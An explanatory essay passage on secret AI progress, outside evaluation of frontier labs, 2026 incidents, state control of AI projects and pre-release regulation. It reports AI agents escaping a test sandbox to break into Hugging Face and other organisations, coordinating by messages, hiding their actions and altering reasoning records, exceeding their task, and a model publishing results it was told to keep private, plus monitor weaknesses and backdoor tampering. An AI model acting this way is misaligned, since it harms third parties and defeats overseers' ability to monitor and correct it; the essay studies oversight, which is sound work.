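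The company would also have new reasons to hide its progress. Evidence of an intelligence explosion could make its rivals try harder, attract foreign thieves, frighten the public into demanding a halt, or lead its own government to take the company over. Kokotajlo lists similar fears and notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off funding.

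Money is the main difficulty for a secretive company too. The post's central guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, but its full range of $70 million to $2 trillion is too wide to rule out much. Private investors have funded projects of this size before. The Gorgon gas project cost energy companies $54 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A company could also continue to earn money by selling weaker models while keeping its best one to itself.

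The post's more original claim is that AI workers make secrets easier to keep. A human researcher may talk after work, whereas a company can record everything that an AI worker reads and writes, question it at will, and erase its memory. A handful of senior scientists could direct thousands of AI workers while other AI systems watched the remaining staff for signs of leaking. This assumes that the AI workers follow instructions. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models published test results that the company had told it to keep private.

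Confidentiality agreements and loyalty to colleagues may hold back an employee who wants to raise the alarm, and the public may not believe one who does. People in the industry make excited claims about AI so often that a message that the intelligence explosion has begun would sound like another of them. The post's author is a little more hopeful about a report that the company's AI has already harmed somebody, and became more optimistic about whistleblowers after a commenter pointed out that they could copy research logs or internal correspondence as proof. The company could also spread false leaks in advance so that nobody would believe a true one.

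Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the president early, because a president who already shares the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor. If the process takes only a few months, even a credible warning might come too late for anyone to organise a response.

The post rates a secret intelligence explosion as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Satellites can see large data centres, foreign intelligence services would probably find out, and the company may need real customers to train its models. One critic in the comments observed that if only one or two firms could do it, governments would know which firms to watch. These are strong reasons to doubt that a company could hide the whole project. They are weaker reasons to doubt partial secrecy, which is close to the situation in 2026. Under partial secrecy, outsiders know that the company has a system better than its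 products, but not how much better it is or how it behaves.

### What openness would cost

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He feared that announcing progress would set off a race, and that somebody who cut corners on safety would win it. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also came to think that the Chinese government would find out anyway, and he points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

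But a rival that knows what a system can do doesn't necessarily know how to build one. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, used this distinction in November 2026 to defend his company's decision to censor much of an outside report on its research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what had sped up Anthropic's work would show others how to go faster, and so make the dangers worse. He accepted that the censorship makes the report harder to check.

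McCandlish's argument for withholding research methods is good, but it is much weaker for test scores, reports of misbehaviour and the safety case, because these tell a rival little about how to train a model. They are most of what Kokotajlo wants companies to publish, and he doesn't want them to release the model itself. However, his plan to give 10,000 researchers access to it is riskier than he acknowledges. Chinese developers already narrow the gap by distillation, which means training their models to imitate a stronger model's answers, and every extra account is another possible source of those answers. Close monitoring would reduce that risk but not remove it.

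A company can also give a few outsiders access and publish only their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information relevant to safety would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Similarly, regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, while customers can't read the loan files.

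Inspectors do more to counter a developer's motive to believe that its system is safe than to make up for the small number of people judging it. Half a dozen inspectors can't replace thousands of researchers who each try something different, but they don't get rich if the model succeeds. They would also make it harder for a developer to speed up in secret during an agreed slowdown, the kind of cheating that Fudenberg and Koh modelled. But the public has to trust the inspectors, and trust that the company has shown them what matters.

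### How far unreleased models run ahead

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before a company announces it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* held that internal models were rarely much better than public ones, but both claims were outsiders' impressions.

Better evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

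METR then looked at one company in much more depth, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any increase came from using AI in research, and whether some bottleneck would soon slow it down. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the list of what they received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, surveys of staff, and about 15 interviews.

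The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks the rate has about doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

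Outsiders who looked only at released models would have seen less of this. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in a document published with a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that the company had not yet launched. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could tell because it had seen the data, which readers of the public version had no way to check.

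The unreleased models also give some idea of how long the gap is. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. When METR published on 5 November, Model 2 had been complete for three to four months, and Anthropic already had two successors. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later that month, may be one of the three.

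A LessWrong post of 24 November derives an average gap of about 5 index points from METR's report. The best score on Epoch AI's own index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch's September 2026 analysis. If a point means roughly the same on both indexes, 5 points is about four months of progress for the industry, and less for a company moving faster than the rest. Both estimates are rough, but they fall near the lower end of Kokotajlo's range.

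Four months is most of the American lead over China, though it is short by the standards of military secrets. More progress would happen in that time if AI kept speeding up AI research. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet do the research by itself. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

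In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistants explain the speed-up. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI assistants were still too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models show one similar jump, in late 2025, which is visible in the public scores. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. Mowshowitz disagrees about the public data. He thinks a single step up could explain the released models but not the internal ones.

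METR can't settle the dispute in public because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose the cuts and state whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, even for Anthropic's own researchers. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident.

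Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, by her reading of the report and the policy, the company seems to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment within weeks. So an outsider raised the question publicly, but Anthropic still holds most of the evidence and interprets its own policy.

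### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Several AI systems misbehaved in 2026 while their developers were testing or training them. These incidents test the secrecy argument because they show how long it took anyone outside each company to find out.

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. From 11 to 13 July, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and announced this the next day.

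The victim went public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months, and they turned out to have broken into a second company as well.

METR investigated with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, one agent noted in its reasoning that breaking into an outside system went beyond its task,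 but carried on because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

The agents were misaligned, and at least one recognised that it was exceeding its task. But they were in a hacking test with the safeguards off, and their actions did not require a secret long-term plan. The incident shows that current systems will break rules to get a good score. It is weaker evidence for the kind of misalignment Kokotajlo fears most, in which an AI patiently conceals that it is misaligned.

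Some of the agents' behaviour does suggest this. Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the agents had tried to hide what they had done and alter the records of their reasoning. The investigators had so much material that they used AI tools to read much of it, and they described those tools as often unreliable. If outsiders need AI systems to find out what other AI systems did, full access to the records may not be enough.

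OpenAI took longer to disclose an earlier incident. An unreleased model, known to the public since May for its skill at mathematics, ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calculates that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company celebrated the model's mathematics without mentioning the misbehaviour. It also withdrew the model from its own staff, without outside pressure, while researchers worked on better controls.

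An OpenAI agent opened files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government, and not just the public, did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The earliest of these tests dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models ran without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that one company's embarrassing disclosure may prompt another to check its records or disclose its own incidents.

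| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of the developer's role | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model posts private results | By mid-May | 20 July | At least 10 weeks |
| OpenAI agent opens Medicare files | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |
| Claude models enter three organisations | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 days after the attack ended |
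| OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | 5 days at most |

Among the break-ins, the delay was shortest in the case where the victim spoke up first. The last incident, which Press Trust of India described in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), is more encouraging because OpenAI reported it within days, but the company was under close public scrutiny by then.

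These cases count both for and against the argument about the first builder. Developers left safeguards off, missed what their agents were doing, or kept quiet about it for weeks. But the incidents became public, the companies published accounts of them, and outside researchers investigated the worst one. A developer determined to hide everything would not have behaved this way.

Known incidents are incomplete evidence because they leave out the ones that stayed hidden. Most known cases left traces on somebody else's computers, but a model that did its damage entirely inside the company would leave no outside victim to complain. Transformer gives the example of a model that fudges some numbers in an experiment, or steers researchers away from a promising idea, while it helps to build its successor. Over six months, OpenAI had increased a hundredfold the share of its computing power used to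 write its own code with AI, so there is plenty of room for such sabotage, which only somebody with access to the company's internal work could catch.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside researchers have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the finished model also reveals little about whether the developer's monitors cover all internal use or how its managers react to bad news.

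Alan Chan of GovAI made a related complaint at the September briefing that Gioino covered. He said models inside the companies may not have gone through much safety testing, and the published evaluations may not represent how the companies use those models.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, are meant to fill this gap. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to using them on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Both companies have since started, on rather different terms.

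Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can ask to remove only narrowly defined kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

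These terms are better than the ones METR had for its November report on the speed of research, which began as a separate project and allowed Anthropic to cut anything non-public. Much will depend on how Anthropic interprets "details of model architecture", but the company would find it harder to hide most of the important evidence under the new terms.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels, and METR is the only one at the top. The others have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level, where it carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and may publish without approval.

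Anthropic had first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for that work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. METR does better because it relies on donations and, according to METR's *Featured Research*, takes no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free, and it could do much less of its work if the companies withdrew that support.

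OpenAI tried a smaller arrangement before the September promises. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside the company to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

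Two people found all this in three weeks, which is good evidence that a few outsiders with access can catch what a company has missed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four good choices but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because they don't give the assessors the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to something stronger.

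The companies still choose their evaluators, set the terms, and could end the arrangements. A developer that wanted to conceal a dangerous system would be the least likely to admit outside evaluators. For now, embedded evaluators improve the odds of catching honest mistakes at companies that want to know about them.

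## Whether a government project would be safer or more secretive

The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI work on terms the companies have agreed to. A government could insist on access, or take over development and build the system itself. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, recommended something close to a takeover when it called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

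### Forms of state control

A state can bring researchers together in a new national laboratory, as the United States did at Los Alamos to build the atomic bomb. It can nationalise existing companies, whose staff then work for the state. Or it can leave the companies private and pay them to do classified work, with officials deciding who may see the research and what the companies may sell.

The commission's proposal is less like Los Alamos than its name suggests, because companies would have kept doing the work. The commission asked Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long-term contracts and to give their supplies the highest military priority.

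A president might gain control without formally nationalising anything. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control who gets essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the government directed enough AI chips to its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the act allows this in practice is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

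As far as the public record shows, the US government had not taken over a frontier developer by December 2026. In October, Donald Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it is a task force that coordinates federal agencies and will not function as a research laboratory. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. A separate Justice Department task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

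The government has gone further as a shareholder. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the administration has acquired or sought a stake. Fifteen of the deals have closed, four have partly closed, and the other 22 have only been announced. The best known is a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Trump said in June that the government might also take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described talks about a stake in OpenAI. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would profit from the company's growth and so have a reason to dislike rules that slowed it down, though it could not direct the company's research.

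Officials can also influence a company the government doesn't own. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November and reinstated him less than two weeks later, allegedly after intense lobbying from the White House.

In China, too, companies build most of the leading models. The state also funds its own laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and in 2021 a state-backed body took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) suggests that Chinese infrastructure investments worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for local prices, could be a first move towards a coordinated national project. They could equally be ordinary industrial policy, since companies need the same data centres to serve their customers.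 The Communist Party's informal power over companies makes it hard for outsiders to tell the difference.

### Fewer rivals at home

Merging the American developers would end the race between them. Hastings-Woodhouse counts this as a key advantage, because a single project could set one threshold for pausing without a less careful domestic competitor gaining from the pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams also usually mean less risk.

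But government control could make the remaining race more hostile. If five teams know one another's capabilities, with µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67%. Merging them into one American and one Chinese project lowers the risk to 42% if the enmity stays the same. If the enmity doubles to 1, because each government would regard the other's victory as a catastrophe, the risk returns to 67%.

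The model assumes a merged team is no more capable than any other, so it leaves out one possible benefit. A project that pooled the chips and staff of several companies might have a longer lead, and it could use the extra time to work on safety. Such a project would also give China a stronger reason to speed up or to strike first.

### Theft, and the price of preventing it

The best argument for state control is that companies cannot protect their models from foreign intelligence services. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher said colleagues had a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab. Most of this evidence is anonymous, and the Harrises blacked out parts of their report, so outsiders can't check much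 of it. But Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing a model a top priority, only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%.

Theft matters for alignment because a rival that steals a model wipes out the lead that the careful builder hoped to use, and can run its copy without safeguards. Tampering may be worse, because an enemy with access to the training data could plant a hidden trigger, a former Israeli intelligence officer warned the Harrises. A model that seemed to obey its makers would then in fact obey somebody else. A data centre with no outside connection contains a misbehaving model as well as keeping out spies.

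This level of security would change how the researchers work. Aschenbrenner's list includes windowless secure offices, constant monitoring, less freedom to leave, and strict limits on what each team may know about the others' work. Such limits would recreate the small, isolated group of judges that Kokotajlo worries about. Aschenbrenner replies that a somewhat slower American effort is better than one that China copies immediately. The slower pace may even improve safety, but having fewer critics is a real drawback.

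A government project might also have a different staff. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that a Manhattan Project for AI could employ foreign nationals, who he writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies. The Harrises see the large number of Chinese researchers as a danger because Beijing can pressure their families. A project that excluded foreign nationals would be harder to spy on, but it would also lose the alignment researchers among them.

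Even then, the secrets might not be safe. Aschenbrenner's examples of successful foreign spying include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, the kind of records that vetting would produce.

A state would also want its AI to do different things. The Harrises want a national project to develop AI that can disrupt rival projects, and they suggest the project might loosen the containment of its AI to support offensive hacking. A military project might routinely run its models with the safeguards off, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

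### Who could review a classified project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven measures to make a centralised US AI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the United States should pursue one.

| Measure | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff report at regular intervals, after set increases in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability |
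| Pause protocols | Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, and longer halts need more senior approval |
| Board oversight | A board of civilian experts has the legal power to refuse further training or internal deployment |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for holes in the safety work, and another estimates the probability of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists follow rivals' progress and plan for crises such as theft or military threats |
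| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an AI agreement |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do in research and requires closer supervision as the work speeds up |

The board is the most important of these. The project would need its approval before training, after the first stage of training, before using a model internally, and before giving the model any new permissions. At each point, the technical teams would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and approval would require a supermajority of the board. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but it has no comparable veto.

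Hastings-Woodhouse models the membership of her proposed AI board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects American nuclear weapons sites. The nuclear board has up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department must respond to the nuclear board's recommendations but may reject them, so she wants Congress to give the AI board binding powers.

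Congress has shown little urgency about oversight. By the end of November it had passed no new law since the companies called for oversight in September, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios report. Qualified board members may be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had never heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for a system much more advanced than today's, so a board that did its job would probably have to stop the project. A government that had started the project to beat China would be under great pressure to overrule the board.

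Existing inspectors general would help a little, because they can demand records from the agencies they oversee, which no private evaluator can do to a company. The Defense Department's inspector general also reports to Congress twice a year, but the reports leave out material that could harm national security if published. That would probably include most of what outsiders would want to know about an advanced AI.

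The government would also be checking its own work. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute makes a related complaint about Washington's shareholdings, comparing the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. A Senate bill would give the Pentagon 30 days to show the defence committees the unredacted terms of its past investments. If Congress needs a law to see the terms of a share purchase, it can't expect to be told promptly when a classified model fails a safety test.

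Ball would leave the companies private and fund government tests for national-security risks. Independent bodies such as METR and Apollo Research would check the companies' safety claims. This would preserve more outside scrutiny than a classified project, but Ball does not propose letting the verifiers stop a training run.

He also asks whether taxpayers would accept spending hundreds of billions of dollars, or even trillions, on data centres. He means this as an objection to nationalisation, but it also suggests a limit on secrecy, because a government that can hide a small programme in the defence budget would struggle to hide one that cost as much as the armed forces.

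Some of the argument over nationalisation is about concentrated power and has little to do with alignment. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving so dangerous a technology to "oligarchs". The Harrises share this worry but point out that a national project could also give a political appointee more power than any leader in history. The system may still fail to do what its controllers intend, whether a company or a government builds it.

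### Who could stop it, and who could object

A president can halt a government project without asking shareholders or waiting for domestic competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse's design would also let a junior engineer halt it for an hour or so. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to stop the production line. Because someone could use this power for sabotage, she suggests that longer halts should need approval from higher up.

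These powers are useful only if the people who hold them are willing to stop. Clayton rejected a pause in an interview shortly before he took over the Super Intelligence Force, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In another interview, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), he said, "The risk of not being first is high." Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

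The companies have asked for limits. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block the training or release of a model, and that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies give up little by making such statements, and the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as a way to burden smaller competitors. But Anthropic had also delayed the training of its next model by six weeks.

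A government takeover in December 2026 would have put the decision to stop in the hands of officials who were less willing to stop than the companies said they were. A different president or a worse accident could make officials the more willing side. A law letting regulators block training seems the better way to give the government the power to pause, because it would not also make the government the builder.

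Employees who disagree would probably be worse off in a government project, though government agencies have some good procedures. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who thinks a decision is unsafe can take it to a three-person panel, ideally from outside their chain of command, and can appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI project to copy this and to let a representative speak for dissenters so they can stay anonymous.

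Legal protection for whistleblowers is incomplete. Federal law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer who suspects that a model is hiding its goals may be unable to show that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

Companies also silence people. A former researcher told the Harrises that laboratories were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. But an employee whose company ignores their concerns can usually resign and describe the problem in general terms to a newspaper, while someone on a classified project could go to prison for doing the same.

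### Whether an authoritarian state would be less careful

Aschenbrenner thinks China might rush through an intelligence explosion and skip the precautions that a responsible American project would take. He gives plenty of evidence of Chinese spying but none about how China treats AI safety.

There are plausible reasons to agree with him. Officials in a dictatorship may be afraid to report bad news, and no free press or independent court can force them to. There are also reasons to doubt him. A party that tries to control everything has good reason to fear an AI it can't control, and it can suddenly halt a company's plans, as it did with the stock-market launch of the payments company Ant in 2020.

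The Chinese government takes loss of control seriously in its official statements. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control. In September 2024 a government standards committee issued a safety framework that mentions AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to seize power from people. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed early warning and emergency response for AI risks. Chinese officials can also use "controllable" to mean that chatbots don't criticise the party, and the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so some of this language has little to do with misalignment. Still, China's statements compare well with Washington's. In January 2025 Trump revoked an order that had required developers of the largest models to share their safety tests with the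 government.

American companies do better in the published tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu an F for safety, while the best American grade was Anthropic's C+.

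These results are more than a year old and mostly concern safeguards and company policy. A model that refuses to help a criminal may still pursue goals that its developer didn't intend. The first tester is also part of the government of China's main rival. And the results describe Chinese companies, so they are weak evidence about how carefully the Chinese state would run its own project.

The best-documented break-ins of 2026 involved American systems. The American models were more capable, and their developers eventually disclosed what had happened, so this record doesn't show that American developers were more careless.

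There is little support for the claim that China would care less about losing control of an AI. The case that a dictatorship would be slower to admit a failure is much stronger, and the Soviet Union is a well-documented example.

### What the Soviet Union hid at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which the treaty banned. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, ran much of the programme. The army also had its own laboratories, including one at Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg.

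On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19 and drifted south, killing at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and nobody had recorded this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machines without a filter. Alibek was not there, and the details may be wrong.

The authorities blamed contaminated meat. This was believable, because anthrax occurs in livestock in the region and people can catch it from infected meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and doctors had to treat the victims without knowing where the disease came from.

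Rumours of an accident reached the West within months, and the US government asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980. Soviet officials kept to their story. In 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present it, and several American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons for years.

The truth came out because people inside the country talked, and because the state that had kept the secret collapsed. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples from the KGB, and these showed that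 the victims had breathed in the spores. In 1994 Meselson's team reported in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19 on 2 April, and that animals had died farther along the same line.

Foreign governments suspected an accident within a year, but an admission took 13 years and a thorough scientific account took 15. In the meantime the programme continued. President Nixon had ended the United States' own biological weapons programme in 1969, but Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues didn't believe this, and they kept racing to compete with it.

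Democracies also keep dangerous projects secret. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one, yet the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. As Hastings-Woodhouse describes, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Other scientists objected in the Franck Report and in a petition by Leo Szilard, and the government dropped the bombs anyway. But the secrecy was much shorter than in the Soviet case. Washington published an official account of the project within a week of Hiroshima, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under civilian control.

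Both analogies make AI look easier to understand than it is. Soviet officials knew that anthrax was deadly, and the atomic scientists could calculate much of what their bomb would do, but the leaders of an AI project might sincerely believe that a misaligned system was safe. A bomb stays where it is until somebody uses it, and anthrax leaves bodies as evidence, but an AI system might act on its own and leave no trace outside the project.

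In other ways the analogies exaggerate how secret an AI project could be. Compound 19 was a small site with no customers. Frontier AI requires huge data centres. The people who know how to build it already work for well-known companies, and many of them are foreign nationals. If the government suddenly hired or silenced them, their colleagues would notice.

The state would not need to keep the secret for long, though. The Manhattan Project lasted about three years and the Sverdlovsk cover-up lasted 13 years, but an intelligence explosion might take only months.

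## Which laws reach an AI system before it is released

Most AI laws start to apply when a developer offers a model to others by selling it, publishing it or building it into a product. A company that uses its best model only to design the next one may never reach that point, and a defence ministry has no reason to release its model. Toh argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must also address "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors".

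How far an existing law reaches an AI system before release depends on whether the law covers models used only internally and the state's own projects, who may inspect a model, and what the inspectors can order. These points often depend on how the law defines a single word, such as "deploy" or "export".

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has this risk. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require access to it, including its source code. The Commission can also make a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall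 the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen during training.

But these duties fall on companies that put a model on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage that guides courts without binding them, a developer's own model is also exempt if it is used only for internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might well be essential to providing it, so the Commission could claim authority over the model. The company would answer that the work is research, and the text supports either reading.

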